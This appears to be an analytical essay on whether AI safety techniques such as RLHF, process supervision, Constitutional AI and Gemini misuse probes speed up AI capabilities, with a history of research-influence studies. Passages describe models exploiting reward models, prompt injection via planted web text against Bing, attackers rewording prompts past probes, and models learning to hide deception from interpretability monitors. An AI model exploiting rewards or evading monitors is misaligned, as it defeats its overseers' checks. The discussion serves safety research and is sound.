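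Another problem with using text-davinci-002 to represent a world without research on human feedback is that OpenAI trained it to imitate the model answers that human reviewers rated highest. This training didn't use reinforcement learning, but it still relied on human feedback, and some people in the discussion would have called it a form of RLHF. If text-davinci-002 was nearly as good as text-davinci-003, the reinforcement learning step added little, but this doesn't show that human feedback added little.

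Published experiments suggest that supervised training was a good substitute for RLHF only for some purposes. People preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's supervised model 73 percent of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), by a separate group, also compared the two kinds of training. On prompts that tested helpfulness, people preferred the RLHF model's answer 44 percent of the time and the supervised model's 30 percent. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they preferred the RLHF model's answer 62 percent of the time and the supervised model's 5 percent. One participant in the forum discussion had guessed that supervised training was not far behind at producing good answers but much worse at avoiding bad ones. Avoiding bad answers may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people.

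### The Bing chatbot as a natural test

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. An outside guess circulating at the time was that Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF. Christiano's critic saw the release as a natural experiment and argued that, if the guess was right, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not.

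Other participants pointed out differences unrelated to RLHF. One thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing's chatbot often repeated itself and two other models trained without RLHF did not. Another noted that Bing's chatbot read web pages, so users could plant text online to steer it, which they could not do with ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT.

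Because of these many differences, Bing is weak evidence about RLHF. It does show that average scores on ordinary questions can miss the failures that embarrass a company, which is a fair criticism of the modest difference Christiano reported. But Microsoft kept the chatbot online and limited conversation length, the kind of crude fix Christiano had expected companies to find.

### Would others have done it anyway?

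Christiano never doubted that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He noted that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the page for a 2024 podcast interview, also credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team at a company with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers would be more convincing evidence, but the critic knew of none between GPT-3 and ChatGPT apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

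Stiennon and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then used it to train a system that wrote summaries. So at least one other group already had the main parts of the method. It lacked OpenAI's large models and budget for human labelling, and its work doesn't show that another company would have had a product ready by 2022.

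Christiano's recollections are mixed evidence. He reports that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. If his work changed their minds, it probably brought RLHF forward by more than a few months. Another participant argued that if others would have done the same work, Christiano's research had no benefit for safety either. The reply was that doing the work sooner still matters. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, the average d over the four years since ChatGPT's release is 0.25, and a safety researcher who needed RLHF for the next experiment also gained a year.

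Christiano thought a stronger argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all. RLHF may have been one of their reasons for doing so. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its models because the smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. If so, GPT-3 was partly a side effect of RLHF research, although the method of training models on large amounts of text came from researchers with other aims.

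### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as adding $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. In comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic started from a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. The critic guessed that this total varies by about 50 percent depending on market conditions and on which products succeed, and that products account for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of the variation due to products to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to the critic for the most successful AI product so far.

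Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. He argued that if one product had such a large effect, then so did good graphics chips, Google's decisions and many other things, and together they would explain far more investment than there was. This objection is weakened by the fact that separate effects can add up to more than the total. As another participant noted, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their effects add up to twice its value. Christiano also corrected his own arithmetic, noting that when causes are independent, their variances add up. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

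Once Christiano understood how broadly the critic had defined investment, the two largely agreed on the $10 billion, which is 2 to 5 percent of the total. They still disagreed about how much time it had saved:

| Step | Christiano's side | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Time gained if this money is typical | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
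| Effect per dollar, relative to typical AI investment | 1 | 3–5 |
| Time gained after this adjustment | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Final estimate, with other effects | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

As a rough check on the first time estimate, if progress were proportional to investment, 2 to 5 percent more money for one year would bring 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. Christiano's side estimated less than a week for a one-year increase, which allows for diminishing returns, and one to two weeks for a lasting increase.

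The two sides disagree about how much each dollar of investment speeds up AI progress. The critic expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go much more directly into building advanced general AI than most AI investment does, and guessed that it would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar. That guess alone turns an estimated speedup of one to two weeks into one of three to ten weeks. The rest of the critic's estimate comes from a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant thought the investment totals were inflated, since even the largest technology companies could hardly spend $50 billion each on AI in a year. But a smaller total would leave the percentage about the same, because the $10 billion is a share of that total and would shrink with it.

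These estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT's release, which RLHF research only partly caused. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which gives 4 to 8 weeks or more. Someone who believes that supervised training would have done nearly as well might attribute a tenth of it to RLHF, which reduces the lower estimate of 1 to 4 weeks to about one to three days. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which is also a few days.

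The plausible range therefore runs from about a day to about two months. Published comparisons make the lowest figures less likely, because RLHF clearly beat supervised training where it mattered most for a public release. The highest figures assume that no other company would have released a comparable chatbot soon afterwards, which is hard to believe given how much Google and others had already invested in language models. One to three weeks seems a reasonable central guess for the speedup that came through ChatGPT. This excludes any head start that RLHF gave to later kinds of reinforcement learning.

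### A rough model of all safety research

Even a few weeks would be a large effect for one line of research, and it raises the question of how much safety researchers speed up capabilities overall. In February 2023 Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that anyone who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously should demand very strong evidence before doing work that advances capabilities. The post, from an AI safety company, rejected the defence that others would do the same work anyway. A forum comment in reply asked for numbers and offered a simple model with three parameters:

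- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much a safety researcher who ignores the issue speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. The comment guesses 10 percent.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The comment guesses 10.

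The harm from capability externalities, as a share of the benefit of safety research, is A × B × C, which comes to between 1 and 10 percent with these guesses. The comment then lowers this to about 1 percent, partly because capability research may account for less than 30 percent of AI progress, with the rest coming from computing power, experience with products and other things.

The result depends mostly on B, as the comment acknowledges. Many people in the safety community seem to put B near 100 percent, and some put it ten times higher for good alignment work. If B is 100 percent, the harm is between 10 and 100 percent of the benefit. If B is 1,000 percent, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit.

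B is also an average, and RLHF suggests that it varies greatly between research areas. Suppose there are ten areas of equal size that contribute equally to safety, and B is 2 percent in nine of them and 82 percent in the tenth. The average is still 10 percent. If A is 10 percent, the harm is 2 percent of the benefit in each of the nine areas and 82 percent in the tenth. Safety researchers as a whole would have little reason to worry, but anyone choosing the tenth area would have to think carefully about whether its safety benefit was as large as they believed.

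Avoiding an area also sets back safety research. According to the comment, giving up 30 percent of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety research by 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and find less that was new. In the example, avoiding only the tenth area would remove most of the harm with much less damage to safety research, if someone could identify that area in advance.

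## How can outsiders tell which safety techniques deployed AI systems use?

OpenAI said publicly that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so nobody disputes that case of adoption. Other safety techniques are harder to find in released systems. A developer may use one without naming it, or mention it without explaining what it was for. Outsiders can draw on five kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

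| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Released code and weights | The model's architecture, and any other component in the release | The rewards used in training, and safeguards that run outside the model |
| Technical reports | Training methods and the reasons for them, sometimes with tests | Where an idea came from, and anything the developer prefers to keep private |
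| System cards (safety documents published with a model) | Safety tests and safeguards | Training aimed at capability |
| Product documentation | Features that customers can use | How the developer built them |
| The system's behaviour | What the system can do | Which of several methods produced the ability |

Anyone can inspect a model's published weights, the numbers it learns in training, to check details such as how many recurrent layers Kimi K3.1 Pro has. But nobody can tell from the weights which rewards shaped the model, and they don't include safeguards that the developer runs separately. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such safeguard. DeepSeek's own service uses a keyword list to flag suspicious conversations, which a second language model then checks against written safety standards. People who download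 R1's weights do not get this system and could not learn of it from the weights.

Technical reports are the main public source on training, although developers are describing their own work in them. System cards focus on safety, but the record they provide is still short. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post by a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that Anthropic only recently began to mention interpretability in its system cards, and describes those uses as experimental.

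Product documentation can show that a feature exists. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, cites Anthropic's documentation as the origin of "interleaved thinking", in which a model reasons before each tool call. That documentation shows that Claude has the feature, but not how Anthropic trained Claude to do this.

Behaviour is the weakest evidence because different methods can produce the same behaviour. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.8 and 79.2 percent on the same mathematics competition. Someone who knew only the scores might have guessed that the two companies used the same training method, but could not have checked.

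### Why silence proves little

Leading developers keep most of their training methods private. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, notes that of the four reasoning models it names (R1, o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5), only R1 has known implementation details.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about other aspects of a model.

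A company's silence about a technique is stronger evidence that it doesn't use the technique when companies usually disclose what they use. Suppose a company is equally likely to use a technique or not, and its documents never mention the technique. If companies that use the technique disclose it 90 percent of the time, the silence lowers the probability of use from 50 to 9 percent. If they disclose it 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 41 percent. An adoption record should therefore include "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no".

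Where a developer does report using a technique, four questions help to fill in the sum for E:

- Who says so? A developer's detailed account of its own system supports a higher u, the probability of use, than an outsider's guess does.
- For what purpose? The technique may help to build the system, or only to watch over it.
- With what measured gain? A test with and without the technique is the best evidence for g.
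- What was the alternative? If another method would have worked as well, d is low.

### Step-by-step supervision

A model that solves a mathematics problem in writing can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision still rewards the model because it judges only the final answer, whereas process supervision judges every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

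For "Let's Verify Step by Step", OpenAI researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and trained a reward model to predict the labels. The model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 give a score of 0.34, so one doubtful step is enough to rank a solution low.

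Lightman and colleagues then had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was right for 78.2 percent of 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of hard problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-trained reward model chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome-trained one and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did clearly better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for both.

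The method was also meant to be safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax, since the safer method raised performance, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. Much the same effect is called a capability externality when it is seen as a possible harm rather than an advantage. Davidson and colleagues listed process supervision among techniques that raise capabilities, with an improvement of about 8 percent over outcome supervision.

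*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the process.

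The two reports contradict each other less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek agrees that process reward models are good at choosing among solutions. Its objections concern reinforcement learning, in which the writing model is trained over thousands of rounds to earn higher scores, giving it far more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The alignment tax was negative in the setting OpenAI tested, but in DeepSeek's setting the gain did not justify the extra computation.

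DeepSeek used a simpler method than process supervision to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. A program checked the final answer or ran the code that the model had written, and a second rule checked the format. Accuracy on the AIME, a math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives this choice some theoretical support. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, the amounts of data needed to learn from outcomes and from steps differ by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, though that factor can still be large in practice. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the simpler method lost the legibility that had made process supervision attractive for safety.

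Reports from 2026 mostly describe outcome rewards for problems with checkable answers. *GLM-5* describes training on mathematics, science and code with binary rewards for correctness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

However, feedback on intermediate work has returned in the training of AI agents. MiniMax, also a Chinese company, trained its M2.5 model with reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of environments. An agent may take 50 steps to fix a software bug, and a single reward at the end does little to show which steps helped, so MiniMax added rewards for the quality of the work along the way. It also added a reward for finishing quickly. Rewarding intermediate work resembles process supervision, but dividing credit among many actions is an old problem in reinforcement learning, so this isn't evidence that MiniMax took the idea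 from OpenAI's paper.

In R1's case, the use term u is close to 1 for *Let's Verify Step by Step* because DeepSeek cites the paper and tried its method. The gain g is about zero, or slightly negative if the attempt delayed the project. A citation classifier could easily count this as a use citation, and anyone who assumed a gain from every use would then wrongly credit the paper with helping to build R1.

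### Feedback from AI models

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train a harmless assistant with fewer human labels. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, the constitution, and learns to imitate the improved versions. An AI model then compares pairs of answers against the same principles, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. In the original version, AI feedback covered only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

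The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes Constitutional AI and similar methods as common in training and as a scalable alternative to purely human feedback. Its report covers methods that members use or are researching, but does not break them down by product. Readers can conclude that AI feedback is widespread among leading developers, but not that any particular model depends on it.

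Open training reports give specific details. To train a reward model for R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward model scored helpfulness, which Anthropic had originally relied on people to judge. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer.

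*GLM-5* combines three kinds of reward for general tasks: fixed rules, trained reward models, and language models acting as judges. It explains that fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, and that trained reward models give steadier scores than language model judges but are easier to exploit.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further and does without the usual reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model itself judges answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. For a letter to a customer, the criteria might be that it answers the question, states the refund deadline and invents no company policy. The judge's verdicts then have to become a single number, for instance

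reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where each s is 1 if the letter meets the criterion and 0 if not, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, a letter that meets two of the three criteria earns 0.67. *Focal Reward* (2026), which studies how best to combine such verdicts, treats rubric-based judges as a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the family to which Constitutional AI belongs. A rubric differs from a constitution in being written for a particular kind of task, and in mostly describing good work instead of harmless behaviour.

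Training on rubrics can raise capabilities considerably. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training GLM 4.6 on simulated customer support work, with rewards from expert-written rubrics. After one pass through the training tasks, the model scored 11.4 percentage points higher on new tasks of the same kind, more than the 7-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Its scores also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three other tests of tool use and customer service.

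These gains are relative to the same model before it was trained with rubrics, so additional training with a different reward might have produced part of them. Rubric training also doesn't improve every ability. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon-Preview, a published model trained on rubrics, with the model it started from. Rubicon-Preview was better on several tests of open-ended writing but worse at following exact instructions.

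Of the four techniques examined here, AI feedback has the strongest case for a large capability externality, because developers now use related methods to improve performance on tasks that no program can check. It is hard to decide how much of this to credit to Constitutional AI. *DeepSeek-V4* explains the use of rubrics and AI judges without naming a source for the idea, but it describes the alternative, RLHF, as requiring extensive human annotation. That expense would have given developers a reason to try AI judges as soon as models were good enough at judging, even without a safety paper. For Constitutional AI, d is therefore probably well below 1 for the rubric methods of 2026, and higher for the assistants that Anthropic trained soon after inventing it.

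### Probes in Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect attempts to use Google's model for cyberattacks. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, state that their findings informed the probes the company has put into public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence of adoption because the developer names both the technique and the product, but it is less clear evidence of which probe Google installed.

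Probes cost little to run because Gemini already computes the activations they use. The usual alternative, having a second language model read every request, can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. The best probes made about as few errors as a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked better still, with the probe's result used when its score was very high or very low and Flash deciding the other cases. One such combination outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

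Long texts caused the most trouble. Suppose a prompt of 20,000 tokens contains 20 suspicious ones in a row. The probe gives each of these a score of 5 and every other token −1, and it flags an attack if the overall score is above 0. Averaging over the whole prompt gives about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 5. Even the improved probes did little against attackers who keep changing their wording until something gets through.

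The probes are clearly meant for safety, and a probe that only flags requests does not make Gemini better at answering them. Their effect on Gemini's cost depends on what Google would have used instead. If Flash would otherwise have checked every request, the combined system cut the cost of monitoring by about 98 percent, which counts as a capability gain under the definition used here. If Google would have had no monitor, or only a keyword list like DeepSeek's as the first filter, the probes made Gemini very slightly more expensive.

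An adoption record also doesn't show whether a technique affected release dates. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' safety frameworks require adequate safeguards before a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities is released. A good, cheap monitor could let a company release such a model sooner. This would contribute to the spread of capable systems, but outsiders couldn't measure the effect without knowing what had held up the release.

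Google's probes also draw on work outside safety. Kramár and colleagues credit a 2016 paper for linear probes and research from 2001 for the practice of sending only doubtful cases to a classifier that needs more compute. They also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better probe designs. Here a capability advance helped safety research, an effect that tracing safety papers into capability papers would miss.

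### Goodfire and interpretability in training

A probe used to monitor a model can also help train it if the developer uses the probe's score as a reward. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wants to develop such methods. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that the company has large corporate customers and has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In one scientific project, Goodfire found that a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease was relying on the length of DNA fragments in the blood.

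Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out the plan for training. Each training example changes many things in a model at once. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide the change into labeled parts, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and discard the slang. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms work. It acknowledges that a developer could solve this toy problem by ordinary means, such as a set of paired solutions with and without the slang.

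The company's first practical example concerns hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them and used its score as a reward in reinforcement learning. This risks teaching the model to hide hallucinations from the probe instead of making fewer. To prevent this, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. The trained model then can't escape detection by changing its internal workings and has to change what it writes. According to Goodfire, hallucinations became rarer, and the probe could still detect them inside the trained model.

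Critics object that training models with interpretability tools makes those tools less reliable for safety testing. Many safety researchers hope to use them to examine finished models, for instance to find out whether a model is lying. If developers have also used the tools in training, a test that finds no signs of lying could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to hide the signs. Some call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. Goodfire proposes training with tools that need little compute and reserving slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that if all the tools depend on the same assumptions about how models store information, training against one set could weaken the other.

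*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research but does not claim that companies should apply it to their most advanced models. It argues that all training optimises for some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody yet knows whether internal measures are worse than external ones. Interpretability has also not been shown to work as a test, so losing it may matter less than critics fear. The author worries most about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, which could teach a model to store information in ways that no probe can read. Using the tools only to improve capabilities, such as writing tidier code, might harm later tests less than using them to train a model not to deceive, because it would not target the signs of deception.

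The defence is weaker on whether companies would adopt the technique too soon. Its author expected that changing the training software would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a large gain. A commenter disagreed and thought the changes would take a few days at most, and the author conceded that running a probe and using its score as a reward would be easier than other versions. Google's use of probes in Gemini also suggests that adoption could be easier than the author expected, since a company that already runs probes on its users' requests has solved part of the problem. Another commenter argued that the burden of proof is reversed in practice, because companies tend to use a helpful technique until someone shows that it conceals bad behaviour. Research could provide that proof, but it would have to come before companies adopt the technique.

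There is no public evidence so far that any leading developer has trained a major model with Goodfire's methods. Its founders say the methods are too immature for the most advanced models. One defender of Goodfire's work doubted that selling the methods to leading developers would be a good business, because there are only about five possible customers and each could rediscover the methods for perhaps $25 million or less. The defender thought companies adapting open models would be a better market. One critic still could not see where else investors expected to find enough profit to justify the company's valuation, and the defender was somewhat confused about this too. The valuation reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show whether customers use the methods.

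If Goodfire's plan succeeds, it will probably also advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Goodfire expects its approach to give a "dramatically better return to scale", with more improvement from the same computing power, and to let models learn from fewer examples. The company says it does not want to build a general superintelligence, but a customer could use efficient training to build one. These are forecasts, and the hallucination result is evidence more about reliability than about efficiency. For now, the measured g is unknown, and leading models are unlikely to use the approach.

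Outsiders may never learn if a developer starts training with a tool it had used only for testing. They can't tell from a model's weights that a probe supplied part of its reward, and developers treat such details as trade secrets. Separating training tools from testing tools therefore reassures outsiders only if they know which tools are used for which purpose. Developers could list this in a system card without revealing how the training worked.

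### Costs and failures in the public record

A safety technique can be adopted without creating a capability externality, because it may have no effect on capability or may reduce it. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward for reasoning in a single language, which makes the reasoning easier for people to follow. When DeepSeek compared the model with and without this reward, it found that the reward made performance slightly worse. If an adoption record shows only that a technique was used, readers can't distinguish this reward from one that made R1 more capable.

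Capability researchers can also use a safety finding and gain nothing from it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the computation attention needs by limiting some of it to nearby tokens. MiniMax tried many arrangements and studied the models' attention patterns, including induction heads, for which it cites the 2022 interpretability paper. Scores on general knowledge did not change, but scores on one test of finding information in very long texts fell from 90 to 72, and MiniMax kept full attention. Someone tracing citations would see that a capability project used an interpretability result, but would have to read the whole passage to learn that the project had failed.

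Accounts of failed attempts are valuable because companies have little reason to publish them. Suppose that ten teams try a safety technique, and it improves the models of three. If teams publish 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, readers will see on average 2.7 successes and 0.7 failures. The technique will appear to work 79 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. Collecting more cases would not correct this error if they were published just as selectively.

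A published failure is most useful when it includes enough detail to judge how fair the trial was. MiniMax gives scores for both designs. DeepSeek explains why it gave up on process reward models but includes no scores in its explanation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects unfolded and uses R1 as a case, notes that DeepSeek's report dates the failed attempts only to the project's "early stages".

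DeepSeek first experimented with small models, and reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. It succeeded only after moving to larger models. If DeepSeek tried process reward models on the small ones, the trial may have failed because of the models' size rather than because of process supervision. DeepSeek itself warns against concluding from its failures that the abandoned methods cannot work.

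## How far can researchers' own accounts of influence be trusted?

DeepSeek's engineers presumably remember whether they tried process reward models on small or large models, and someone could ask them. Interviews can also uncover uses a company never published, attempts a team dropped without a record, and ideas engineers took with them when they changed jobs. Only the people on a project can say what they would have tried next if they had never seen a particular paper, and their answer is the best available clue to d, the share of a gain that depended on that paper.

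All of these accounts come from memory, and people have reasons to remember some things better than others. In the patent survey, inventors on the two sides of a citation gave different accounts of it. Participants in the 2023 debate about RLHF also disagreed about how important RLHF was, although they had watched the same events.

Nobody seems to have published a study based on interviewing AI developers about which safety research they used. The best evidence on how well this method works comes from older studies of weapons and medicine, which reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

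### Safety researchers who founded AI companies

In an online discussion of whether safety work speeds up AI, one participant argued that most estimates leave out the main effect, which is safety researchers' role in creating AI companies. The participant credited Anthropic and OpenAI with a large part of the past decade's progress in AI capabilities and said safety researchers were closely involved with both. On this view, an estimate that ignores that role will be badly wrong, even if it traces the papers carefully.

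Another participant accepted this about the past but expected the effect to shrink. When those companies began, few people took the prospect of human-level general AI seriously, so people worried about its dangers made up much of the small group willing to build it. Many machine learning researchers now take it seriously, so one more person who enters the field out of concern for safety should add much less. The first participant replied that most of these researchers talk about advanced AI only because it has become socially acceptable, and that people who think for themselves about what such AI will look like still speed up progress by working out what to build next. The participant cited Anthropic, whose staff take ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than most and which caught up with its rivals from far behind. One company's success is weak evidence for this, since Anthropic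 also had experienced staff and a lot of money.

A founder's influence isn't necessarily the influence of the founder's research. Suppose a team publishes a safety paper, gains a reputation from it and leaves to start a company. If the first investors say the paper persuaded them, part of the company's later work counts toward the paper's influence, but none of it does if they would have backed the team anyway. Only interviews can distinguish the two cases. They should include investors and early employees as well as founders, because a company that presents itself as careful benefits from saying that safety research inspired it.

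### Tracing weapons back to their origins

In the 1960s the US Defense Department used interviews to find out how much its new weapons owed to recent research. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), covers 20 military systems, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer and a torpedo. A team of scientists and engineers studied each system in four steps:

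1. They compared it with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that was new.
2. They asked the engineers who had used each new item where it came from, whether a document or a person.
3. They interviewed that source, asked the same question, and continued until they reached the originator.
4. They recorded each contribution as an "event", meaning a new idea and the work that tested it.

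In one event, in 1957 and 1958, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory found a way to calculate a satellite's whole orbit from the shift in its radio frequency during a single pass overhead. The work took about six months, and the result was used in a navigation satellite, one of the 20 systems.

The teams documented 710 events. In a 1967 summary, Sherwin and Isenson, who headed the project, classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Only about two events, or 0.3 percent, came from undirected science, meaning research that aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. The defense sector had paid for 95 percent of the events. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) recounts that research ordered for a particular purpose came into fashion in Washington, and President Johnson said in 1966 that it was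 time "to zero in on the targets".

The teams found that ideas passed from scientists to engineers largely through personal contact, which supports the use of interviews because such contact leaves few written traces. But they also found that researchers seldom knew all the places where their work had ended up, so the teams had to start from the weapon and work backward. For the same reason, someone who asked only safety researchers about the influence of their papers would miss many uses.

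The results depended heavily on how experienced the investigator was. The teams spent about three months on each system and probably identified between a third and a half of the events that a longer search would have found. They also studied only systems that worked, so, as the report acknowledges, nobody could conclude that the conditions behind these successes would produce more of them.

### The opposite answer

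Scientists attacked Hindsight's results. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a report in the magazine Physics Today, describes federal officials who doubted that the results had any direct bearing on basic research but wanted to use the same methods to study it. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study.

That study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), followed five civilian innovations back to their sources: oral contraceptives, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. It sorted the events behind them into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development. About 70 percent were non-mission research, the nearest equivalent of Hindsight's undirected science.

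Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps then studied heart and lung medicine. They objected to policymakers applying lessons from military hardware to medical research. As Grant and colleagues describe the study, about 40 doctors listed important clinical advances, and 40 to 50 specialists voted for the top ten, which included heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With help from 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required, examined about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 as essential. They reported in 1976 that 41 percent of the essential articles had no clinical aim and that 62 percent described basic research. They called their conclusions "diametrically opposite" to Hindsight's.

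| Study | What it traced | How far back | Share credited to basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 0.3% undirected, 9% for all science |
| TRACES | Five civilian innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% non-mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | As far as they judged essential | 62% |

### Why the studies disagreed

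Much of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES comes from Hindsight's time window. Its teams counted nothing from before 1945, and most of the systems date from the 1950s and early 1960s, so an idea had at most about 20 years to reach a weapon. According to the final report, research ordered for a purpose took about nine years to reach a system, and some undirected research took 20 or more. The window therefore excluded most undirected science. In TRACES, non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, just outside Hindsight's window.

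The new calculation for the navigation satellite relied on the Doppler effect and Newton's laws of motion, but neither counted as an event because both fell outside the window. The Hindsight report concedes that a tally of every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would far outnumber the events it recorded. Sherwin and Isenson likewise wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science reached engineers mainly through established theories, handbooks and university courses.

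The choice of cases also had a large effect. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with an earlier one and ignored what the two had in common, which favours recent engineering, while TRACES followed whole inventions. Even within the heart and lung study, 17 percent of the articles essential to blood vessel surgery had no clinical aim, compared with 56 percent of those essential to drugs for high blood pressure. Someone who had studied only one of those advances could have reached either side's conclusion, depending on which one they studied.

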